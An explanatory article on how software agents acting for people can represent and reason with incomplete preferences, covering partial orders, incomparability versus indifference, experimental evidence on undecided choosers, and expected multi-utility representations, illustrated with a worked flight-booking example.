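# Representing incomplete user preferences for delegated decision-making agents

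## What does it mean for an agent to know only part of what a person prefers?

Software agents now buy, book, schedule and bargain on people's behalf. To do this well, an agent needs some record of its user's preferences. Standard decision theory assumes a full ranking, in which the user either prefers one of any two options or finds them equally good. Agents rarely have such a ranking. Preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked are called incomplete or partial preferences, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists have spent decades working out how to record them and act on them.

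*Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2014) introduces the idea with an imaginary customer, Bob, who wants piano lessons. Carl offers him a class of five at 15 dollars per person or one-to-one lessons at 35 dollars. Mary offers a class of three at 20 dollars per person or one-to-one lessons at 40 dollars. Bob thinks five pupils are too many, so from Carl he would choose the one-to-one lessons. Mary's one-to-one lessons seem overpriced compared with her small class, so from her he would choose the class. He does not know whether he prefers Mary's class or Carl's one-to-one lessons, and wants to attend the trial lessons before deciding. This is different from finding the two equally good, in which case he could choose by flipping a coin.

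Alice wants an agent to sort through a very long list of smartphone offers on eBay. Ideally, the agent would have a total order, which ranks every offer against every other. Alice can rank operating systems, colours and brands separately, but she cannot say which feature matters most. She prefers her third-choice brand with her favourite operating system to her second-choice brand with her second-choice system, but she also prefers her favourite brand with her second-choice system to her second-choice brand with her favourite system. Even ignoring price, three systems, four colours and three brands make 36 kinds of phone and 630 pairs to compare. She finds that giving the agent a total order takes about as much effort as comparing all the phones herself. Bonatti and colleagues would instead let the agent use a partial order to discard what it can and give Alice a shortlist. When she chooses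 from it, she can also use knowledge that nobody thought to write down beforehand.

### Definitions

A preference relation is the record of which options a person holds to be at least as good as which others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) takes "at least as good as" for its basic notion and derives strict preference and indifference from it. Li, Vo and Kowalczyk (2012), in *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information*, who design software negotiators, add incomparability in the same way. For any two options X and Y there are four possibilities:

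| X at least as good as Y? | Y at least as good as X? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The user strictly prefers X |
| No | Yes | The user strictly prefers Y |
| Yes | Yes | The user is indifferent |
| No | No | The options are incomparable |

A relation is complete if no pair falls in the bottom row. It is transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z. Transitivity has critics too. The encyclopedia's entry describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may find each as good as the next and still clearly prefer the first to the last. Bonatti and colleagues nevertheless keep transitivity. They drop only completeness from the standard axioms and add one that limits how a person may rank gambles over incomparable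 options.

The result is a partial order, which is a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. (It may also contain ties, so mathematicians would call it a preorder.) Bob's four lessons make six pairs, and he has ranked two of them. An option is undominated if the user strictly prefers no other available option to it. Given what Bob has said so far, Mary's class and Carl's private lessons are undominated and the other two are not.

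A utility function gives every option a number, and it represents a preference relation if X is at least as good as Y exactly when X's number is at least as high as Y's. Because any two numbers can be compared, a single utility function cannot represent a gap in the ranking. An agent that stores one number per option has therefore filled every gap, whether or not it had grounds to. The result is at best a completion, meaning a complete ranking that keeps every comparison in the partial order and adds the missing ones.

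A choice often doesn't require a complete ranking of the options. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of a person who is choosing among five objects and knows that she prefers the first to all the others. Her choice doesn't depend on how she would rank the other four.

### Four flights

Suppose an agent has to book one of four flights. It scores each from 0 to 1 on cheapness and on speed, and computes a flight's utility as *w* times cheapness plus (1 − *w*) times speed, where *w* is the weight the user gives to cheapness. The agent knows only that *w* lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Flight A is cheap and slow, B is fast and expensive, and C and D fall between them.

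| Flight | Cheapness | Speed | Utility at *w* = 0.3 | Utility at *w* = 0.5 | Utility at *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

C has a utility of 0.6 and D a utility of 0.5 whatever the weight, so the agent can rank C above D without learning anything more about the user. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, use the term "necessarily preferred" for an option that ranks above another under every model of the user that fits the known facts.

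The other comparisons depend on *w*. A's utility is 0.2 + 0.7*w* and B's is 0.9 − 0.7*w*, so A is ahead of B when *w* exceeds 0.5. A is ahead of C only when *w* exceeds 4/7 (about 0.57), and B is ahead of C only when *w* is below 3/7 (about 0.43). All of these thresholds fall inside the range, so A, B and C are mutually incomparable. D is incomparable with A and B, but C dominates it, so only A, B and C are undominated.

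C beats D on both scores, so the agent could have ranked C above D without knowing anything about *w*. The range of *w* matters when each flight is better on one score. A flight that scores 0.65 for cheapness and 0.45 for speed is cheaper but slower than C, and it beats C only when *w* is above 0.75. An agent that knows *w* is at most 0.7 can drop that flight, but an agent with no limits on *w* would have to keep it.

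The range of weights also contains more information than the partial order the agent derives from it. For these four flights, the partial order only places C above D, and it has twelve completions without ties. Only four of the twelve come from a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, so an agent that saves the partial order and discards the weights can no longer rule out the other eight. For instance, the ranking A, B, C, D is a completion, but no weight produces it, because A ranks above B only if the weight is above 0.5, and B ranks above C only if the weight is below 3/7.

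### The small-improvement test

Incomparable options and equally good ones are easy to confuse, since in both cases the user prefers neither. A small improvement to one option distinguishes the two cases. Suppose the airline slightly reduces A's fare and journey time, raising its scores to 0.92 and 0.22. The new flight gains 0.02 in utility at every weight, so it is strictly better than the old A. If A and B had been equally good, then by transitivity the new flight would also be better than B. But B still has higher utility whenever *w* is below about 0.486, so the new flight is not better than B, and A and B were therefore incomparable.

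By contrast, an agent that knew *w* was exactly 0.5 would score A and B equally at 0.55, so the small discount, which raises A to 0.57, would make A the better choice. A larger improvement can decide the choice even when the agent knows only the range. If A's cheapness stayed at 0.9, its speed score would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.6 for A to score at least as high as B at every weight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the test, for preferences, from a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954, through a version that R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa, to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. In the best-known example, from Joseph Raz, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career would still not seem better than the musical one. Wang's *AI Agents and Hard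 Choices* (2025) applies the test to choices that an agent makes for someone, such as whether to book a holiday in Lisbon, which costs less, or in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Wang sketches an agent that contains several reward models, each with slightly different weights on the user's objectives, and that treats a choice as hard when the models rank different options first. Small improvements do not bring these rankings into agreement. The flight agent works the same way, but uses a continuous range of weights instead of Wang's finite set.

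Philosophers still dispute what the test proves. Some think the two careers can be ranked but people lack the knowledge to rank them. John Broome and others attribute the result to vagueness. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. *The small improvement argument* (*Synthese*, 2008) argues that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but holds that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". An agent booking a flight can ignore much of this dispute, because on each account a small discount may fail to settle the choice, and an agent that had recorded A and B as equals would be wrong to take the discounted A without further thought. The possibility of ignorance is harder to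 ignore, because the agent may be able to help if the person is only missing information.

### What the agent has not learned and what the user has not decided

The range from 0.3 to 0.7 has two possible explanations. The user may have an exact weight, say 0.45, that the agent hasn't learned, or she may have no exact weight and regard any trade-off within the range as reasonable. The table of utilities is the same in both cases. Cailloux and Destercke describe this as the contrast between "absence of knowledge" and "knowledge of absence", and think that both readings can be legitimate in different settings. Economists use both readings. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) mentions a rational person who cannot decide between alternatives, and also a voter whose ranking is complete but whose recorded votes reveal only part of it.

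Alice is mostly a case of unlearned preferences. She could judge any two phones, but it is hard to convey all those judgements to the agent. Bob has no preference to convey, at least until he meets the teachers, after which his gap will probably close. Wang's traveller may be worse off, since he can know everything about prices in Lisbon and architecture in Barcelona and still have no preference. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences divides gaps more finely, according to how they could close. A gap may close in exactly one way, because the person has a complete ranking but hasn't discovered it yet; in several ways, with nothing yet to determine which; or not at all. The entry's example of the last is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

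A stored record seldom shows which case the agent is dealing with. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) examines a format that stores preferences feature by feature. In this format, two options can be incomparable because the user reported nothing about some feature. They can also be incomparable because she reported on every feature but not on how the features combine, which is roughly Alice's situation. The paper proposes calling the first case strong incomparability and the second weak incomparability, so that an agent could at least see where information is missing.

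Observed choices are no better a guide to whether a person has a preference. In *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, Danan (2005) points out that an undecided person who has to choose will choose something, and that a person with complete preferences could have made the same choice. Wang lists three ways a traveller could come to make the same booking for Lisbon: he preferred it, he picked it arbitrarily, or he began without a preference and deliberated until he had one.

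The difference matters most when the agent asks a question. If it asks the user whose weight is 0.45 to choose between A and B, she picks B, and the agent can infer that *w* is below 0.5. A ranks below both B and C in that range, so the agent can rule it out. The user who has no exact weight, if given no way to say so, may pick B because it appeared first on the screen. The agent then draws the same inference and rules out A, even though she had nothing against it.

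Cailloux and Destercke make the same point about a single piece of information. Suppose an agent learns that, of three options, the user strictly prefers none to the first. If she has a complete ranking without ties, the agent can infer that she prefers the first to both of the others. If her preferences have real gaps, the agent can infer only that she strictly prefers neither of the others to the first.

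An arbitrary answer can be hard to spot afterwards, because later answers may be consistent with it. In a 2003 experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They could rank the products but had no settled amounts for them, which is a fair description of a partial preference. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in Economics*, reports a meta-analysis of 53 studies that found that such numbers have a moderate influence, smaller than the early experiments had suggested.

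Asking a person the same question again may reveal that their first answer had no preference behind it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which discusses people who rate language-model outputs for training, calls such answers "non-attitudes" and distinguishes them from preferences that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. The paper recommends repeating a question in a later session and rewording it. Answers that vary wildly suggest a non-attitude, while partly consistent answers may still carry some information about what the person cares about.

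An agent cannot always learn a preference by asking, because the user may not have formed one yet. A first-time buyer of hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, cannot say how much of it she wants. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) sorts product features by what a user needs before she can form a view. An agent can ask about price, but for other features the user must see actual examples, and for some she needs a technical explanation first. Which features fall into each group varies from person to person. The model assumes that one suitable example or explanation is enough and that the user never changes her mind afterwards, though the paper acknowledges that real people may not behave this way.

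The agent can also let the user postpone the choice. Danan treats a person as undecided between two options if she strictly prefers postponing to committing to either now. Someone who finds the options equally good might postpone too, so Danan adds a small gain for committing at once. The indifferent person would then commit, while Bob, who wants his trial lessons, would presumably turn down a dollar off for committing now.

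## Do people have complete preferences for an agent to learn?

If everyone had complete preferences, any gap in an agent's record of them would be missing information, which the agent could get by asking enough questions. It is hard to tell from people's choices whether their preferences are complete. Most experiments use forced choice, where subjects must pick one of the options, and, as Danan noted, undecided people also pick something.

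Inconsistent choices are better evidence of incomplete preferences, but they are still ambiguous. Someone who picks A over B and later B over A may be unable to rank them, but she may also be indifferent, have made a mistake, or have changed her mind. Adding an "I don't know" option helps only if the experimenter has a sensible way to pay people who choose it. If a coin toss decides what they get, people who like leaving things to chance will choose it too.

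### Letting people skip the question

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) avoided the payment problem by paying people according to what their answers implied about a different question. They recruited more than 1,300 people online, 639 of them for the main experiment. Each gamble paid one amount if Merriam-Webster's word of the day, three days later, was a verb, and another if it was not. Subjects compared 25 gambles with each of two fixed ones, one paying $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and the other paying $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise.

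For each pair of gambles, subjects could rank one higher, rank the two equally, or say they did not know. An algorithm used their answers to predict which gamble each person would prefer in a comparison they had not faced, and that prediction determined their payment. The algorithm ignored "don't know" answers, so subjects who were unsure had a reason to say so, because a guess could make the prediction wrong.

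In the main sample, 39 percent of participants said "don't know" at least once, but the answer made up only about 3 percent of all responses. Those who used it did so about three times in fifty questions on average, and the most undecided person used it 17 times. Participants seem to have understood that "don't know" meant something different from "the same". When a gamble appeared beside an identical copy, 93 percent called the two equal and under 1 percent said they didn't know. The gambles that people called equal also tended to be similar, while those they could not rank differed more in their payoffs, like the cheap slow flight and the expensive fast one.

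The share of people reporting a gap rose to 76 percent in a separate group of 200 who faced more complex options. These options were complex in an unusual way, with some payoffs shown only as symbols standing for an unknown amount between $0 and $20, and others as long arithmetic expressions containing those symbols. About half the group could not rank the arithmetic gambles. Nobody could have worked out the exact payoffs, so at least part of the rise reflects missing information. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how people handle a complicated but fully described product.

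People in the main sample also made all the comparisons under forced choice, with only two answers available. There, 95 percent reversed at least one strict preference they had stated when free to skip. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal gaps of which the person is unaware, and on that reading 98 percent of subjects have incomplete preferences. That figure is less striking than it looks, because subjects reversed 14 percent of their strict preferences and each had stated about 44 on average. If everyone made mistakes at that rate, independently across questions, only about one person in a thousand would have no reversals. Subjects did make some mistakes. When one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word of the day turned out to be, they failed to rank it higher 11 percent of the time.

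The pattern of reversals is better evidence. The more often some people skipped a comparison, the more often others reversed it, with a correlation of about 0.8 for each of the two fixed gambles. Forced choice also made people slightly less coherent. About 4 percent of forced choices broke transitivity, compared with 1.7 percent of the strict preferences people stated freely, or 3.3 percent counting stated ties. These effects are small, and Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choice probably captures people's tastes fairly well in tasks as simple as theirs.

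### Uncertain tastes and uncertain facts

A person who cannot choose between two insurance policies may not know how likely she is to fall ill or how much risk she is willing to bear. Economists call the first problem imprecise beliefs and the second imprecise tastes, and they have a formal model for each. An agent could help with the first by looking up rates of illness, but it cannot look up how much risk she is willing to bear.

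Nielsen and Rigotti chose the word of the day because people would be unsure how often it is a verb. Afterwards they asked each subject for a probability and whether they were certain of it. Forty-seven percent were uncertain. Of these, 43 percent had reported a gap in their preferences, but so had 36 percent of those who were certain. Uncertain subjects with a wide range of probabilities were no more likely to report a gap than those with a narrow range.

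No payment depended on these answers about certainty, so a second test matters more. Two new groups of about 150 people faced the same gambles with a stated probability, one third for one group and one half for the other. Only 11 percent were now unsure of the odds, yet 37 percent still reported a gap, close to the 39 percent in the main sample. Measured by single comparisons, gaps fell slightly, from 3 percent to 2 percent, among people who thought the chance was near one half, and did not fall among those who put it near one third. Most of the gaps in this experiment therefore seem to come from tastes, and more facts about verbs would not have closed them.

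Imprecise beliefs may still produce gaps. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) looked for them in a setting where tastes should play no part. Subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger. Everyone wants to win the bet, so subjects could only be unsure about which shape was larger.

### Answers that complete preferences rule out

Halevy and colleagues object that the skipping method does not guarantee that honest answers pay best, and that a person who would rather toss a coin than take either gamble cannot express that preference to the algorithm. Nielsen and Rigotti concede that they cannot rule out manipulation, since they told subjects little about how the algorithm worked. They defend the method by noting that 86 percent of the strict preferences people stated to the algorithm matched their choices under ordinary payment.

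The shape experiment tests whether any complete ranking could have produced people's answers to several related questions, without asking them whether they have a preference. The 218 subjects, students at the University of Toronto, went through 12 rounds, and a winning bet paid 30 Canadian dollars. For each shape, they stated how likely they would have to be to win a lottery for the same prize before they would trade the bet for it. They could give a single number or a range. If a student answered 45 to 55 percent for the left shape, she kept the bet when the computer drew a lottery with a chance below 45 percent and got the lottery when the chance was above 55 percent. In between, a coin toss decided. In a third question, subjects could bet on the left shape, the right shape or any mix of the two.

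Suppose she answers 45 to 55 percent for both shapes, which seems reasonable. When the lottery offers a 55 percent chance, she has chosen a coin toss between the left bet and the lottery, although she could have had the lottery outright. If her preferences are complete, she must like that coin toss at least as much as the lottery. The same is true of the coin toss between the right bet and the lottery. General models of complete preferences that explain why people randomise add an assumption called convexity, which says that someone who likes each of two things at least as much as a third also likes any mix of the two at least as much as the third.

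Mixing the two coin tosses equally gives her the 55 percent lottery half the time and a bet on left or right at random the other half. The random bet wins exactly half the time because one of the shapes must be larger, so her overall chance of the prize is 52.5 percent. A student with complete preferences would have to like a 52.5 percent chance of the prize at least as much as a 55 percent chance, which is absurd. A student who tossed the coin because she could not rank the bet against the lottery avoids this problem, because her choice did not imply that she liked the coin toss at least as much as the lottery.

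The ranges must also fit the third question. A student who puts everything on the left shape has turned down a mix of three parts left to one part right, which is equivalent to a coin toss between the left bet and a 50 percent lottery. She should not want a coin toss between the left bet and a 45 percent lottery, which is worse, so her range for the left shape should not extend below 50 percent.

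Students gave two exact numbers in 59 percent of rounds, and these answers mostly fit standard theory. They gave at least one range in the other 41 percent. In 43 percent of those rounds, or about one in six of all rounds, their answers were incompatible with complete and convex preferences. The incompatibility came more often from a mismatch between the ranges and the bet than from the ranges alone. About 73 percent of students gave incompatible answers at least once, and 42 percent did so in three or more rounds.

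Among students who answered at least four of five quiz questions correctly at the first attempt, 63 percent still gave incompatible answers at some point, so confusion about the intricate procedure does not seem to be the whole explanation. One could also keep completeness and reject convexity or the weak form of transitivity that the argument needs. Halevy and colleagues think completeness is more likely to be the assumption that fails, partly because a simple model of incomplete beliefs fits the average answers well. They add that they did not design the experiment to test that model.

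Two rounds show that a comparison is harder to settle when the options differ in more than one respect. In one, students compared two squares, and in the other, two rectangles with almost exactly the same areas as the squares. They bet on the larger shape about equally often, 58 percent of the time for squares and 55 percent for rectangles. Yet half the students gave 50 percent for both squares, as an indifferent person would, while only 18 percent did so for the rectangles. For the rectangles, 54 percent gave at least one range, against 32 percent for the squares. Students could compare the squares by side length alone, whereas rectangles can differ in both height and width. Most things an agent buys also differ in more than one respect.

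### Tossing a coin and paying to wait

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) ran an experiment close to the small-improvement test. Participants won €15 if they drew a ball of the right colour from one of two urns. One urn contained red and black balls in unknown proportions, and the other had a known mix. Participants made 21 decisions, with the known mix changing by five balls in a hundred from one to the next. Each time, they could choose an urn or take a middle option, in which a coin flip determined the urn. Someone who finds a 40 percent chance exactly as good as the unknown urn ought to find a 45 percent chance better, so an indifferent person has reason to use the coin at most once.

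Forty-eight percent of subjects used the coin more than once. When a sure payment of €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, 90 percent used the coin at most once, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the repeated use. The samples were small, with 35 people in the first experiment and 40 in the second after exclusions.

Some people may choose the coin because they like randomising, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. *Ranges of Randomization*, by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, reports that many people like to randomise, even when the options are not almost exactly tied. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) therefore added an experiment to *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, the published version of the urn study, to separate this motive from an inability to rank the urns. According to the summary in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), half of the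 people who repeatedly chose the coin were never willing to pay a small amount for it, which fits an inability to rank the urns. About a third were always willing to pay, which suggests that they wanted randomness itself. If those proportions apply to the first experiment, about a quarter of its subjects had incomplete preferences, rather than half.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues used headsets, which are closer to what a shopping agent would handle. Students at St Andrews saw all 26 menus of two or more that can be made from five headsets. One group had to choose a headset from every menu. The other could postpone choosing, at a cost of 50 pence or a pound if that menu later determined their prize. Among those who could postpone, 35 percent did so at least once, and these students postponed at nearly half the menus. The rate of postponement was about the same when students learned nothing new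 by waiting as when they could try the headsets on before their final choice.

Among students who could postpone choosing, 71 percent made choices free of reversals and cycles, compared with 57 percent of those who could not. Part of this difference arises because people who postpone make fewer choices and so have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues adjust for this, the difference falls from 14 percentage points to about 4. In a further experiment with gambles, the groups did not differ significantly overall.

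The effect seems to be concentrated among people who find decisions hard. Among the third of students who scored as most indecisive on a questionnaire, 78 percent were fully consistent when they could postpone and 47 percent when they could not. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72 and 70 percent. These comparisons are not adjusted for the number of choices, so the benefit to indecisive people is probably smaller than it appears.

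### How much is just indifference?

People's choices might also shift because they have a complete ranking with many ties. Requiring them to pick one option hides both ties and gaps in their rankings, so some experimenters have let people pick several options at once.

Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 people 50 menus of gift-card pairs and let them choose as many pairs as they liked from each, knowing that they would receive one. The choices of 72 percent came close to fitting a complete ranking, and 83 percent of those rankings contained at least one tie. The standard for "close" was generous, allowing up to 15 of a person's 50 choices to be set aside as mistakes. Also, a person who cannot rank two pairs might well choose both, and that single choice would look the same as one made by someone who finds them equally good.

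The distinction may still show up in the pattern of choices across menus, and Bouacida (2021) tested for it in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*. His 214 subjects chose among four paid tasks (adding, spell-checking, copying and a memory exercise) and could earn a bonus of up to a cent by picking more of them. More than half of the choices included several tasks. The choices of about 40 percent of subjects fit a complete ranking with ties, and allowing the ranking to be incomplete did not raise that share. A different model explained 96 percent of subjects. It gives each person one complete ranking, but how far down that ranking they will accept an option depends on the menu.

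This is the most direct evidence against incompleteness as an explanation of inconsistent choice. A model that fits nearly everyone may be too flexible to tell us much, though Bouacida argues that this one still rules out a good deal. His results also count against the idea that forced choice makes people less consistent. Of the subjects who had to pick one task, 57 percent were consistent, compared with 40 percent of those who could pick several. The two figures are not quite comparable, because sets of options can conflict in more ways than single picks. Either way, the finding is awkward for an agent that draws up shortlists, because it suggests that whether a user accepts an item may depend on what else is on the list.

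Ties can't explain every inconsistent choice, however. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of gambles five times each. Even if we count every change of mind between showings as a tie, only 26 percent of subjects fit a single complete ranking across all 75 decisions, and more than half of those fit one only because of the ties.

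### Does practice help?

That experiment mainly tested whether people become more consistent with practice. They received no feedback or new information, and could postpone any choice for a small fee. In the first round, 34 percent chose as if they had a complete ranking without ties. By the fifth round, 57.5 percent did, and the average time per decision had fallen from about 21 seconds to 8. People who learned to be consistent scored higher on a test of cognitive ability than those who did not.

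Between 15 and 16 percent of subjects postponed at least one choice in the first round, and the same proportion did so in the last. Seven percent postponed at some menu all five times they saw it. Practice seems to have corrected mistakes but not reduced postponement, as one would expect if some of these subjects had no preference to discover. But the fee was small, and a few may have postponed just to avoid the effort of choosing.

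Even the people who became consistent may not have discovered a ranking they already had. Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that some of their subjects used rules of thumb to complete their preferences. A person who adopts a rule such as "take the safer gamble" in the second round will look consistent by the fifth. Ariely's students showed a similar consistency around an arbitrary starting price.

### What a designer can take from the experiments

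None of these experiments gives a rate of incompleteness that an agent could assume for its users. The stakes were low, nobody was delegating anything, and a figure such as 39 percent depends on how many questions people answered. But incomplete preferences were more common when options were far apart or differed in several respects, so a user will probably have a preference between two similar kettles but may not have one between a city flat and a house in the country.

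An agent can let the user answer "equal" and "can't say" separately without losing many answers. In the main gambling experiment, people chose "can't say" so rarely that an agent asking fifty questions would lose one or two answers on average. An agent that uses forced choice should not treat every reversal as a gap in the user's preferences, because people often make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. It can ask again, and there is some reason to trust later answers more than early ones. If the user still can't say, more facts may help, but the gambling experiment suggests that often they won't.

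If a user has no settled trade-off between price and speed, an agent booking her flight may use a default, such as weighting the two equally. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) argue that any procedure for producing a complete ranking from incomplete preferences involves a normative choice. They are writing about how governments compare people's well-being, but the same is true of the agent's equal weights, which express the designer's opinion about how the user should travel.

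## How does utility theory work without a complete ranking?

An agent that knows a user's weight on cheapness only to within a range can still rank flight C above flight D without a default weight. But flights run late and travellers miss connections, so a booking agent also has to compare gambles. The standard theory for comparing them, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, assumes a complete ranking. Economists and computer scientists have since built versions without that assumption. These versions give the same results for many choices but differ on whether an agent can gain by tossing a coin.

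### What completeness adds

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome is a lottery with one entry. In its usual modern form, the theory places four conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes. The other two are:

- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change how she ranks them.
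- Continuity: her preferences do not jump. If she finds one lottery at least as good as another at every probability approaching some value, she still does at that value.

A person who meets all four conditions has a utility function such that she finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

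Independence is a condition on preferences between lotteries and would be a poor one for preferences between physical blends. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) points out that few people's tastes satisfy independence for actual mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar. A lottery over the three is different because the person gets only one of them.

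*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) gives an example that shows what completeness contributes. A person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea. With the chances reversed, she prefers the lottery. If her preferences are complete and continuous, there is some chance of tea in between, say 60 percent, at which she finds the lottery and the cocoa equally good. If coffee has a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1, the cocoa then has a utility of 0.6. But she may be unwilling to name a break-even point, and then we know only that the cocoa's utility lies between 0.25 and 0.75. She can still rank the three drinks themselves, so her preferences are incomplete only when lotteries are involved.

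Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts of their own, and McCarthy and colleagues quote them calling it "very dubious" that completeness is an appropriate idealisation. Aumann went further. He thought that all the axioms misdescribe real people, but that completeness alone is also hard to accept as a standard of rationality. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and others are too complex for her to have any intuition about. He saw no reason why rationality should force her to decide in such cases. (One reply is that gaps let others exploit her over a series of choices, which depends on how she chooses from one step to the next.)

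### One utility function that respects the ranking

Aumann proved that much of utility theory holds without completeness. A utility function still exists that values lotteries at their expected utility and gives a higher number to one lottery than another whenever the person strictly prefers it. However, a higher number no longer implies a preference. Many different functions meet these conditions, even after fixing the zero and the unit. For the cocoa drinker, 0.4 and 0.6 are both acceptable utilities for cocoa.

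Aumann still needed a form of continuity, though a weaker one than usual. Suppose that every mixture of *x* and *y* with some chance of *x*, however small, beats *z*. Aumann's condition requires only that *z* is not strictly better than *y*. McCarthy and colleagues use a stronger version, which requires *y* to be at least as good as *z*. Even the weaker condition excludes some people, such as a traveller for whom the smallest saving outweighs any difference in speed.

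For the flight agent, any weight strictly between 0.3 and 0.7 gives a utility function of Aumann's kind, provided that the scores also measure the user's attitude to risk. A weight of 0.5 puts C (0.60) above D (0.50), as it should, but it also puts C above A (0.55), a preference the user has never stated. An agent that maximises this function will not go badly wrong, because it will always pick an undominated option. But which one it picks depends on the arbitrary choice of weight. A weight of 0.35 selects B, 0.5 selects C and 0.65 selects A.

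In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) showed that the paper's Theorem B is false as stated and that Theorem C needs a corresponding change. Theorem B holds if a finite number of linear functions define the person's ranking, or if a stronger continuity condition replaces the original one. It should hold for the flight agent, because two linear functions, one for each end of the range of weights, define the agent's whole ranking.

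### A set of utility functions

An agent that wants to keep track of the gaps can store several utility functions at once. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that a suitable set of functions reproduces an incomplete ranking exactly. Write *p* ≿ *q* for "*p* is at least as good as *q*", and E_p[u] for the expected utility of *p* under the function *u*. There is then a set *U* of utility functions such that

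*p* ≿ *q* if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every *u* in *U*.

This is the multi-utility representation. The person strictly prefers *p* if every function rates it at least as high as the other lottery and some function rates it higher. If one function rates *p* higher and another rates it lower, the two lotteries are incomparable. The theorem requires a ranking that is transitive, places each lottery at least as high as itself, and satisfies independence and continuity. The outcomes must also form a compact metric space, as any finite list of flights does.

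A set of utility functions can represent an incomplete ranking for a geometric reason. By independence, only the difference between two lotteries matters, so if C is better than D, moving a tenth of the probability from D to C is an improvement whatever else the lottery contains. Adding two improvements or scaling one up gives another improvement, so the improvements form a convex cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any closed convex cone is the set of solutions to some collection of linear inequalities, and each inequality here corresponds to one utility function. If the ranking were complete, then for every change, either the change or its reverse would be at least as good as no change. The cone would then fill half the space, and a single inequality, hence a single utility function, would describe it. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations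 of preferences over lotteries*, argues that several well-known proofs in this area implicitly use the same strategy.

Leonetti also showed that, when each lottery has finitely many possible outcomes, the theorem holds if the full set of outcomes is finite or countably infinite, but can fail for any uncountable set. McCarthy and colleagues found a further condition under which it holds in many of the uncountable cases. These limits don't affect an agent that books from a finite list of flights.

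The set *U* is unique only in a loose sense. It represents the same preferences if we rescale a function, add a constant to it, or include an average of functions already in the set. The flight agent therefore needs to check only the two ends of the range, *w* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.7. The difference in expected utility between two lotteries is linear in *w*, so if it is at least zero at both ends, it is at least zero everywhere between.

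Uniqueness also means that preferences over lotteries reveal far more about the weights than the partial order on the four flights does. Suppose the user must choose between C for certain and a lottery that gives her A with some probability and D otherwise. At a weight of 0.7, A is worth 0.69, so the lottery is worth as much as C when the chance of A is 10/19, or about 53 percent. If her weight could be as high as 0.8, the lottery would match C at 38 percent. The probability at which she stops preferring C therefore reveals the upper end of her range of weights, and a similar choice with B in place of A reveals the lower end.

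A utility function in the set can score two options equally even when the user strictly prefers one of them. Suppose flight E scores 0.85 for cheapness and 0.35 for speed. Its utility equals D's when *w* is exactly 0.3 and is higher at every other weight in the range, so the user strictly prefers E. Evren (2014), in *Scalarization methods and expected multi-utility representations*, notes that the set Dubra and colleagues construct typically includes such functions. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, proved that a set without them also exists. For the flights, dropping the weights 0.3 and 0.7 and keeping those in between leaves the ranking unchanged.

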